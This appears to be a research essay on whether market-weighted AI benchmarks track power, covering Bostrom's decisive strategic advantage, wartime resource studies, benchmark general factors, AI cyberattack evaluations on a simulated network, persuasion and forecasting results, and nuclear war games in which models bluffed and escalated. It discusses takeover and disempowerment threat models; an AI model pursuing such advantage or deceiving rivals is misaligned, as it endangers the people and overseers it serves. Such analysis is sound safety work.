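Power is relative, so an ability that everyone has may give nobody an advantage. Another commenter objected that benwr's standard would keep rising, because humans with AI tools could form stronger and stronger groups, which an independent agent might never overtake. benwr accepted this possibility in principle but did not rely on it, because AI agents could adopt many of the same aids, though not a surgical implant that sharpened human thinking.

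The skill an actor needs to dominate depends heavily on its rivals. Bostrom describes a threshold of ability above which a "wise singleton", meaning a patient and internally coordinated actor with no opponents, could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. The threshold appears to be low enough that humanity's existing intelligence would meet it, but we are not coordinated and we have opponents. A superpower, by contrast, has to exceed the abilities of the rest of civilisation.

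Pruet and colleagues describe how a small advantage over a rival could also have a sudden effect. In a military campaign, a move can look attractive for several steps and then turn out to be a trap. Suppose seeing the trap requires planning 12 decisions ahead. An army that improves from 5 decisions to 11 still walks into it, but one that reaches 12 avoids it. An opponent who can plan 12 decisions ahead can set the trap once it knows that the other side can't. Averaging planning scores would hide this threshold, because the improvement from 5 to 11 would count six times as much as the one from 11 to 12.

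Rivals may also act before anyone has a decisive advantage. A country that is behind has little reason to attack if AI improves gradually, since it would lose more from a war than from waiting. But if it expects AI to give its opponent overwhelming power within months, it may attack while it still can. A government's belief that a rival is about to gain such an ability can therefore be enough to cause a war.

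### What the lists leave out

All of these lists include abilities that could let a small group or a machine impose its will on many people or cause great harm before they can respond. The lists otherwise differ in purpose, because Bostrom and benwr are interested in winning, and so include strategy and resources, while the companies focus on harms they can test for and try to prevent.

None of the lists gives weights. Hendrycks and colleagues give equal weight to the ten mental abilities in their AGI score, but they assign no weights to their strategically relevant types of AI. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* sets separate thresholds for each danger, called "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. A model that reaches the level for cyberattacks needs safeguards even if it is useless at biology, so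 the framework requires no comparison of the two.

Weights derived from the lists would be hard to defend. Weighting Bostrom's superpowers equally would give economic productivity 17 per cent. Counting how often each ability appears in the table would give hacking 21 per cent and strategy 12.5 per cent, but strategy would get less weight only because companies find it hard to test.

A deeper problem with weights for power is that each ability adds a fixed amount to a weighted average, whatever else the system can do. A system's strongest ability may matter most if, as Bostrom suggests, one superpower can be used to acquire the others, but its weakest may matter most if success requires skill, money and access together. In Cotra's related example of farming, removing all the people would stop production completely, and removing all the machines would probably reduce it by well over 90 per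 cent. These losses add up to more than 100 per cent, so they cannot serve as weights in a task distribution.

We can still use the lists to find what a market-weighted test misses. An evaluator could check whether a system can hack a power grid or design a pathogen without deciding how the value of that ability compares with the value of accounting work. But to rank two systems by the power they confer, the evaluator would need to know who will use them, with what resources and against whom. The same model could be decisive for a government, helpful to a company and almost useless to an agent working alone on a laptop.

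## Does economic strength turn into military and political power?

An AI system that can't plan a military campaign might still make its owner rich enough to hire people who can. Merchant, the hypothetical system that masters every commercial task and fails every power-relevant one, would then lead to power indirectly, and a market-weighted test would partly measure power. The more reliably wealth turns into power, the more of it the test would measure. Political scientists have studied this link among states by comparing rivals' resources with the outcomes of their wars.

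### The larger economy that lost

In 1839 Britain went to war with China after Chinese officials destroyed a large stock of British merchants' opium. China had about 410 million people and the United Kingdom about 27 million. The economic historian Angus Maddison's widely used estimates put income per person at roughly $600 in China and $2,000 in the United Kingdom, in 1990 dollars. By these figures, China's economy was about four and a half times as large. China still lost, and in the 1842 treaty that ended the war it gave Britain Hong Kong and a large payment in silver, and opened five ports to British trade.

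Much of China's output was food eaten by the people who grew it, so the government could not spend it on a navy. The ruling Qing dynasty had around 800,000 soldiers on paper, but many served in small garrisons across the empire and worked as police. Britain could concentrate its ships where it chose, and its steamships could travel up rivers.

The political scientist Michael Beckley uses this rivalry in *The Power of Nations* (2018) as one of his examples against measuring power by GDP. He argues that power depends on net resources, meaning what a country has left after paying to feed, police and protect its own people. Those costs would be very hard to add up for every country over two centuries, so he substitutes GDP multiplied by GDP per head, which is high only for countries that are both large and rich.

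Anders, Markowitz and Fariss (2020), in *Bread Before Guns or Butter*, use subtraction instead. Their measure, surplus domestic product, is a country's GDP minus what its population needs for bare subsistence:

surplus = GDP − (population × cost of subsistence per head)

The table shows both measures for the war, assuming that subsistence cost $400 per person. Chinese incomes in this period are uncertain, so it also shows the results if they were $500 instead of $600.

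| Measure | China at $600 a head | China at $500 a head | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $246bn | $205bn | $54bn |
| GDP × GDP per head (in trillions) | 148 | 103 | 108 |
| Surplus domestic product | $82bn | $41bn | $43bn |

With Maddison's figures, both corrections greatly reduce China's lead but still give the wrong winner. With the lower estimate of Chinese income, both put Britain ahead. The product of GDP and GDP per head is higher for Britain if Chinese income per head was less than about 26 per cent of the British level, and it is 30 per cent in Maddison's figures.

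There is reason to think the true figure was lower. Comparisons of what money could buy in each place put north-western Europe further ahead of Asia than Maddison's method does. Broadberry, Guan and Li's *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* finds that income per head in China's leading region kept pace with Europe's until the eighteenth century, then fell substantially under the Qing. The per-head measures therefore probably point to the correct winner, but only by a narrow margin, and the war was not close. Neither measure includes steamships or the skill of their commanders.

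Both measures also involve a choice of weights. Beckley multiplies by GDP per head once, but the argument for net resources doesn't require that exact weight. Raising GDP per head to the power of 1.3 would make Britain the stronger side even on Maddison's figures, and an analyst who knew the result could easily be tempted to choose that exponent.

### Picking the winner

A single war can't show which measure works best, so Beckley also tested how well each one predicted the winners of wars and lesser disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years. GDP multiplied by GDP per head did better than both GDP alone and the Composite Index of National Capability, which scholars have used for decades. That index averages a state's shares of the world's population, city population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. All six grow with a country's size, so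 populous poor countries score highly. Beckley then reran recent studies from leading journals with his own measure, which fitted the data better in most of them.

His results support a modest version of the claim that wealth brings power, one that counts wealth per person as well as total wealth. They give less support to using GDP alone, which is the measure "economically valuable" most naturally suggests when people compare countries.

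Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the capability ratio, which researchers usually calculate from the composite index, is barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes end. The ratio is one side's score divided by the sum of both sides' scores. If one state has 8 per cent of the world's capabilities and its rival has 2 per cent, the ratio is 0.8.

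They then used machine-learning algorithms to determine how to combine the same data. The resulting score predicts outcomes about ten times better than the ratio does. The data in the old index therefore did contain information about power, but averaging lost much of it. Unlike the algorithms, an average has to give steel the same weight in 1990 as in 1914 and let more soldiers always make up for less steel, or the reverse.

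The new score may still predict poorly, even if it is ten times better than the old ratio. If the old ratio removed 1 per cent of the errors a guesser would make, for example, the new score would remove about 10 per cent. But it was useful enough to change some conclusions. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier study with their score, they found that conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from the existing arrangement was much the stronger one, which contradicts the original study's conclusion. In replications of 18 other studies, the new score usually improved the predictions.

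Wealth can have a large influence on which states get their way even if it poorly predicts who wins disputes, because a state that expects to lose will often give way before a dispute starts. Suppose a rich country threatens 100 poor ones, and 90 of them concede at once. The other ten resist because they have mountains, a powerful ally or an unusually good army. A dataset of disputes would contain only those ten, so wealth would look like a poor predictor even though it had decided the other 90 cases.

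### When the stronger side loses

To win a war with its wealth, a country must first turn that wealth into armed forces and then use those forces effectively. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, provides evidence on the second step, because his measure of strength doesn't include money. He multiplies a state's population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the result for the stronger side, since strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. A war counts as unequal if the stronger side still has at least a five-to-one advantage.

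A state can meet this threshold with a smaller advantage than it might seem to require. Having 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent is enough, because multiplying the two ratios gives a ten-to-one advantage before halving.

The stronger side won 71.5 per cent of unequal wars between 1800 and 2003, but its share of victories fell in each successive half-century, according to Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005).

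| Period | Unequal wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

The last figure represents 21 wars out of 43, so a handful of different results would have moved it by 10 points. But the fall from 88 per cent is too large to be explained by the small sample, and Arreguín-Toft finds the same trend when he divides the record into periods of five or ten years. The type of war also changed, as many of the later ones were struggles for independence from colonial rule, in which the weaker side only had to hold out until the other withdrew. Arreguín-Toft accepts that these wars may be a special case, but replies that something about them would still have to outweigh the expected effect of power.

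Arreguín-Toft argues that the results depend on how the two sides' strategies interact. A strong army that tries to destroy the enemy's forces does well if the enemy stands and fights, but can waste years if the enemy turns to guerrilla warfare. Andrew Mack's older explanation is that the stronger side has less at stake, so its public or its elites eventually tire of the war. That fits the American defeat in Vietnam. But Arreguín-Toft points out that the inequality in power stayed about the same from one half-century to the next, so if it produced unequal resolve, the results should have stayed about the same too.

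On either explanation, the weaker side succeeds because of something that no measure of output includes. Steinback and Childs (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *The Deficiency of Disparity* from three wars in which an outmatched power won or forced a stalemate: the Russo-Japanese War, the recent war in Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine. They emphasise military doctrine, readiness, geography and the ability to move forces to where the fighting is. Strategy seems to matter a great deal in these wars, and it appears on Bostrom's list of superpowers but on neither AI company's list of dangers.

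### What wealth buys, given time

The war between Japan and the United States is evidence for both sides of the argument, because GDP was a poor guide to the early fighting but a good guide to the outcome. *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) notes that in 1938 Japan had roughly half the population of the United States and a tenth of its national product, yet built a navy that could challenge the American one. In the six months after it attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Japan conquered Malaya, Singapore, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. American shipyards and aircraft factories then produced far more than Japan's could, and Japan was defeated in 1945.

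There is a strong case that economic strength turns into military and political power over decades. A rich country can buy weapons, pay scientists to design better ones, lend money to its allies and replace what it loses. With ten times its rival's output, it can also try again after a failure that would leave an army dependent on a single plan with nothing.

A simple model shows why this takes so long. Suppose military equipment loses value at 10 per cent a year, and the armed forces are at the level that their budget can just maintain. The economy then doubles overnight, and the defence budget doubles with it. If *M* is the stock of equipment compared with its old level, then after *t* years

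M = 2 − e^(−0.1t)

The forces have only 10 per cent more equipment after one year, 39 per cent more after five and 86 per cent more after twenty. If a country's economy didn't grow but it raised defence spending from 3 to 30 per cent of GDP, much as Ukraine did after 2021, it would have 86 per cent more equipment after one year. These figures are illustrative, and no country's factories could absorb a tenfold budget increase that quickly. But in a short war, a country's willingness to spend can easily matter more than the size of its economy.

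Turning wealth into military power also depends on the people who run the armed forces. Daniels and Chang recall that the US Air Force preferred bombers with crews to long-range missiles, which were more likely to survive an attack, until President Eisenhower pressed it directly to adopt the missiles. Many European states could have paid for mass armies like Napoleon's but did not copy them, even after his string of victories, because such armies threatened the hierarchy inside their own forces.

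Daniels and Chang doubt that a useful universal measure of power exists, partly because inventions keep changing what power depends on. Before the Industrial Revolution, a group's military strength depended mostly on how many soldiers it could raise. Afterwards it also depended on factories and access to raw materials. Railways made steel more important, and nuclear weapons made uranium more important. Daniels and Chang expect that with AI, power will also depend on computing power and organisations that can use it well. The weights in any measure of power would therefore go out of date, as market weights do, and probably fastest during the sort of change that AI might bring.

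### A lead that feeds itself

The evidence so far concerns economies that differ by a factor of two, five or ten. AI might produce much larger gaps. In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AGI would fade, as technological leads usually have, and when it would grow until the other side could no longer catch up. Sytsma calls the second situation a decisive economic advantage, by analogy with Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

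The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, only two equations matter:

yearly change in quality gap = −a × (quality gap) + b × (use gap)

yearly change in use gap = c × (quality gap) − d × (use gap)

Here *a* is how fast the follower catches up in quality by copying and research, and *d* is how fast it catches up in use. The term *b* measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and *c* measures how much better AI encourages wider use. If *a* and *d* are both positive, the lead grows without limit when

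b × c > a × d

Suppose *a* and *d* are both 0.14, which would close half of either gap in about five years if nothing else happened. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, the lead takes about 17 years to halve. If they are both 0.2, the lead grows by 6 per cent a year. Because the model measures gaps in logarithms, the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's then grows faster each year. A leader that starts with 20 per cent more income than the follower, half of it from better AI and half from wider use, would have 100 times the follower's income after about 54 years.

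Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. A different loop can arise when hardware is scarce. The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it use more AI, learn more from that use and earn still more. The shortage can then protect the leader, because the follower can't afford to build the hardware it lacks. The lead can also grow because better AI speeds up AI development, in which case *a* becomes negative and the quality gap widens by itself.

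Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND newsletter post about the study, reports that between 40 and 60 per cent of the runs reached a hundredfold income gap that was still widening. Those percentages depend on which assumptions were included and how often, so they are not odds. It is more informative to compare the loops among the runs that reached the threshold: 96 per cent involved AI speeding up its own development, and only 82 runs reached it through use and investment alone. In this model, economic dominance therefore usually involves AI research, which has almost no weight in a market-weighted test because its payroll is small.

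The median run took about 10 years to reach the threshold if AI was accelerating its own development and about 14.5 years if it wasn't. Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt after noticing the gap. The strongest policy slowed the leader's research and its access to hardware. Even when the leader already had five times the follower's income, this policy prevented dominance in over 90 per cent of the cases that relied on use and investment, but in only 12 per cent of those with accelerating research. Adopting a weaker policy early worked better than waiting to adopt a stronger one.

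The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, which is a much stronger condition than outperforming people at most work. Sytsma shows that relaxing this assumption doesn't necessarily prevent a decisive advantage. The model also assumes that the follower catches up at the same rate however far behind it falls. If a larger gap made copying more attractive, runaway growth could instead produce a very large but finite lead.

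The post's model traces income gaps, not military or geopolitical power, and it leaves out allies and other countries. The post acknowledges this limit, which is the most important one for the question of power. A hundredfold income gap would surely matter. If both blocs spent 3 per cent of their income on defence, the leader would outspend the follower 100 to 1, and if the follower raised its share to 30 per cent, the leader would still outspend it 10 to 1. But the economy of the United States is already something like a thousand times the size of North Korea's, and North Korea's nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely unattractive. To turn economic dominance into military dominance, the leader would also need a way to disarm the follower or defend itself against retaliation, and the model has no variable for either.

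### Labour as bargaining power

Within a country, economic tasks might carry political weight more directly. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments, companies and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. A state depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI systems do the work instead, that reason weakens, even if nobody stages a coup and no machine has hostile aims. People could lose their influence gradually, and losing it in one area could make it harder to keep in another. For instance, companies that no longer needed workers could lobby a government that no longer relied on those workers' taxes.

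If this is right, market weights have some political meaning. Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. AI then does the work that made up half the national wage bill, and the displaced workers find no other paid work. The government loses 30 per cent of its revenue unless it taxes the owners of AI systems, and if it does, it comes to depend on those owners. This shift would have little to do with AI's skill at planning campaigns, and a test weighted by wage bill would measure it quite well.

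The best objection is that people whose labour was essential have often had no power. The cotton economy of the American South relied on enslaved workers, who could not vote, own property or leave. By contrast, few employers need retired people in today's democracies, but politicians work hard to win their support. Both cases suggest that influence depends more on having rights that somebody is willing to enforce than on being useful.

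This objection shows that useful labour isn't enough for influence and that individuals can have influence without it, but not that a whole population could keep its rights if nobody's labour mattered. Retired voters live among taxpayers, police officers and soldiers who are still needed and who mostly support the same rules. The nearest comparison is with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need less from their citizens. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Established institutions may therefore survive a large fall in the value of labour, though Norwegians still do most of Norway's work.

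The wage bill is also only a rough measure of bargaining power. A few air traffic controllers can stop a country's flights, which gives them more leverage than a much larger number of shop assistants. If AI took over 60 per cent of paid work, the people who did the remaining 40 per cent might have more leverage than before, since everything else would depend on them. Workers' influence could last well after AI had taken over "most" of the work, then fall sharply as AI took the last essential jobs.

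### From states to AI systems

Unlike a state that grows rich, an AI system has no army, territory or right to tax, and its earnings belong to whoever owns it. The English East India Company is a more useful precedent than most countries. It began as a trading company, acquired an army of more than 200,000 men and came to rule much of India, so commercial wealth can turn into political power. But it did so under a charter from the British state, which took over its territory and troops after the Indian rebellion of 1857. An AI company that earned a great deal would likewise depend on a government that could tax it, regulate it or seize its data centres. GDP statistics would not show whether the company or the government would win a conflict between them.

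The studies of war show that adding up resources is an unreliable way to predict who wins, even among states, which are well equipped to use them. The total value of the tasks an AI system can perform would probably not be a better guide. But the studies can't be used to estimate how fast AI would convert wealth into power, because every state in them relied on people. An AI model with both skills could switch from accounting to codebreaking in an afternoon, on computers that were already running, while a country would need much longer to retrain its accountants.

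A market-weighted score is therefore a better guide to power when the owner has more time to turn income into military strength. Over twenty years, a high score for a country's AI systems would be a fair sign that its armed forces would grow stronger, provided the country kept the income and chose to spend it on the military. In a crisis that lasted a month, the extra income would hardly matter, because a country can't build a warship or train a crew that quickly, however much it spends.

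## Do AI systems gain economic and power-relevant skills together?

Even in a short crisis, a country can use any power-relevant skills its AI systems already have. If a single underlying ability drives all of a system's scores, a market-weighted test will track those skills even if none of its tasks need them. Similarly, a teacher can often guess a pupil's physics mark from the maths mark. The guess works only if pupils who do well in maths tend to do well in physics and the teacher knows how much harder the physics paper is. There is good evidence that AI systems' scores on the usual tests rise and fall together, but much less evidence about which skills reach human level first.

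### One ability or several

Researchers look for a shared ability by collecting many models' scores on many tests and calculating the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the component's share of the variation is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Ten unrelated tests would give a share of 10 per cent, while ten tests with correlations of 0.7 would give 73 per cent.

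An early study of this kind, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a stronger general factor than psychologists find in people, where it typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in test scores. Ilić and Gignac suspected that the similarity of their tests had inflated the result, and they declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence. One factor also dominates in newer studies, including Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *One Capability or Many?* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Their methods differ, so the shares of variation they report are only roughly comparable.

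| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation from one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | – | 12 | 79% |
| Epoch AI | – | up to 39 | about 50% |

One reason for the high shares is that AI models improve over time at almost everything, so old models do badly on most tests and new ones do well. Suppose commercial skill and hacking skill both rise by 10 points a year, and each model departs from the trend by about 5 points in each skill, with the two departures unrelated. The two skills then have a correlation of 0.92 across models released evenly over six years, but only 0.25 across models released within a single year. The six-year correlation would help someone forecast when skilled hacking systems will arrive,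 but it would hardly help anyone decide which of this year's models is the best hacker.

Krakauer grouped models by release date and found that, on four tests, the first component's share fell from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80 per cent for the next six months and 64 per cent after that. The decline coincided with the arrival of models specialised in reasoning. However, the last period contains only four models, and with so few, the share would be at least a third even if the tests had nothing in common.

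Epoch AI also compared how different tests rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. Although 0.68 is a high correlation, knowing a model's result on one test reduces the typical error in predicting its result on the other by only about a quarter.

Studies of larger samples also find patterns that the general factor doesn't explain. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found a general ability plus a separate ability for each test. Larger models reliably had higher general ability, but gains on one test sometimes came with losses on another. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found that a single factor fitted the data, but that two sets of mathematics questions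 had more in common than that factor could explain.

The number of factors also depends on which models and tests researchers choose, according to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 29 models that found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) does not settle the question, because developers and leaderboards run different tests on different models and too few scores overlap.

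These studies mostly use tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, so a strong general factor in them doesn't show that persuasion or campaign planning depends on the same ability. The evidence is mixed even for paid work. *One Capability or Many?* checked economic benchmarks in two ways, by how their scores fit together and by what the scores predict, and the results conflicted.

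### Why the scores rise together

A general factor could have two very different causes that produce much the same scores. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work to supply each one.

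If the link between economic and power-relevant skills is deep, a company that trained a model only to do accounts and draft contracts would also make it better at planning a campaign, even if the company didn't want that. If the link is contingent, planning would improve only if somebody paid for the training. Market-weighted scores would then track the skills that customers buy, and a defence ministry could secretly develop the others without changing those scores.

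Epoch found a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker component. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and carrying out long tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised this pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. But the component was only borderline statistically significant, and the models that scored highest on it date from 2024 and 2025.

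### What the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one number for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

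The formula gives each model one capability number, so it assumes a single broad ability. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field. It also prefers tests that are economically valuable, diverse, widely used and still difficult enough to separate models.

Even if this assumption were exactly right, economic and power-relevant skills could reach human level years apart. For example, an invented hacking test might have a difficulty of 145 and an invented freelance work test a difficulty of 169, both with *a* = 0.15. A model with a capability of 160 would score about 90 per cent on the hacking test and 21 per cent on the freelance work test. If capability rose by 12 points a year, models would reach 50 per cent on the hacking test two years earlier than on the freelance work test. A forecaster could predict either score exactly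 from the other, but only if they already knew both difficulties.

The general index can't provide those difficulties for most power-relevant tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI. Epoch then rescales each specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. Readers can use the rescaled indices to identify a model that is unusually good at hacking for its general level, but not to compare long-run progress in hacking with general progress.

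A model can depart from the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an earlier version with about fifteen cyber tests and estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Most of those tests measure how well models exploit known software flaws, and Epoch found it less clear that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding new ones.

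### Hacking ahead of freelance work

GPT-6 Astra completed only about 21 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but it succeeded far more often in a test of network attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested it on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

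| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network followed many recommended defensive practices, and its builders had not deliberately planted a way in. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results therefore show what the models can do against a well-built but undefended network, and don't show what a member of the public could do with them.

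Progress has still been fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network that AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk, and AISI considers its own test results consistent with that rating. A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI's tests were closer to the second criterion.

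Other results show limits to what models can do. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware as well as simulations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 per cent of "Easy" challenges, 30 per cent of "Medium" ones and 39 per cent of "Hard" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed between 14 and 17 per cent at each of these levels. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

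As the invented example above shows, a single ability can produce a gap like the one between GPT-6 Astra's scores of 21 and 100 per cent if one test is much harder. The scores therefore don't establish that hacking and paid work require unrelated abilities. Agents also struggle with the visual files in the Remote Labor Index, whereas an attacker works mostly with text and commands and can quickly tell whether a step has worked. Some of the gap probably comes from weak visual skills more than from poor judgement.

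But GPT-6 Astra would still have failed a test requiring success on more than half of freelance projects when its developer gave it the highest rating for cyber risk. Anyone who waited for a system to pass that economic test before worrying about hacking would have waited too long, even if both scores depended on a single ability.

### Training skills apart

Developers can also try to remove a dangerous skill while keeping the useful ones. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The model therefore failed twice as many tasks.

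But the predecessor had scored only 33 per cent. Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than that. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so most of the improvement in hacking remained without the material that taught it directly. This fits AISI's view, described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, that hacking ability increasingly appears as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy.

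That is the best evidence for a deep connection between an economic skill and a power-relevant one. But programming is a favourable case, because it is both well paid and close to hacking. The evidence also depends on how thoroughly Moonshot removed the material, and a model may have learned some of the same techniques from ordinary texts about network security.

Safeguards also separate the skills by controlling who can use them. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to get around restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's staff, or anyone who stole the model, could still have access to the underlying ability.

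### Persuasion, forecasting and crises

Persuasion seems to depend less on general ability than hacking does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far conversations with 19 AI models changed people's political opinions. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part, and the conversations covered 707 issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27 per cent. Both made more difference than personalising the arguments or using a larger model. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

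A political party could therefore train a fairly modest model to persuade, and the change would barely show in the model's score on paid work. However, the experiments measured opinions after short conversations with paid volunteers, which is very different from winning an election or holding a coalition together. The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026.

Forecasting is closer to strategy, since a government that can predict what its rivals will do has an advantage. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026 in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, and that no AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on a separate set of questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a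 statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small that spring, but a year earlier it had been 20 points.

AI systems thus caught up with professional forecasters while the best agent was still failing most freelance projects. But forecasting public events is easier than predicting an enemy's actions, because an enemy hides information and may change plans after learning that someone has predicted them.

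Simulated crises come closest to the decisions that matter in war, but they are the hardest to score because an imaginary crisis has no established correct response. For the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark, researchers gave seven models 400 scenarios on topics such as escalation, intervention and alliances. Some models recommended escalation more often than others. The results measure the models' tendencies more than their skill.

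In *AI Arms and Influence* (early 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models bluffed and tried to work out what their opponents believed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was passive in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, a difference that a single score for "strategy" would hide. The games had winners, so they show which model beats another, but they don't show whether any of them could outplay an experienced diplomat.

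### Why dollars don't carry over to defence

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* that defence needs its own tests. The paper contrasts military work with fixing software, where a tester can price each solved problem and add up the labour saved. A military plan has no such price. Its quality depends on the risk to soldiers, the political aim, the law of war and an adversary trying to deceive the planner, and a commander may have to trade one of these against another.

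CSIS proposes measuring time saved on decisions, reduction in errors and mission reliability under uncertainty. Its preferred method is an uplift study, which compares people doing the same task with and without AI. Suppose staff officers without AI notice 12 of 20 traps hidden in a set of war plans, and officers with an AI system notice 17. The uplift is five traps, or 25 percentage points, and calculating it doesn't require assigning a dollar value to each trap.

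The argument is convincing about prices but weaker against the rest of the economic method. The Remote Labor Index tests whether a reasonable client would accept a piece of work, and an examiner could similarly judge whether a reasonable commander would accept a plan. CSIS itself recommends testing AI systems like junior staff officers. But an examiner can't convert accepted plans into money and add them to the value of other work, as the economic method does.

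Few such tests exist. CSIS found that the number of studies of language model benchmarks on a public archive of research papers grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2 per cent concerned defence, and most of those covered cyberattacks or biological security. The Pentagon has guidelines for testing AI but, according to CSIS, no active collection of benchmarks based on military work. CSIS was proposing to build one, so it had a reason to emphasise the gap. Its count would also exclude classified tests.

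EdgeRunner AI has made a start on tests based on military jobs. The company's 2025 report, *EdgeRunner 20B*, describes written tests for combat arms, combat medics and cyber operations, along with a larger test of general military knowledge. The company trained a small open model from OpenAI on military documents. The resulting model matched or beat the far larger GPT-5 on nearly all of these tests, while its results on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

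This result is direct evidence that training can raise a military score without raising general ability, and a market-weighted test would probably have missed the improvement. But EdgeRunner tested its own product, and knowing the manuals is a small part of fighting. The result supports the contingent view for military knowledge, much as Kimi's result supports the deep view for hacking.

### The measurements that would settle it

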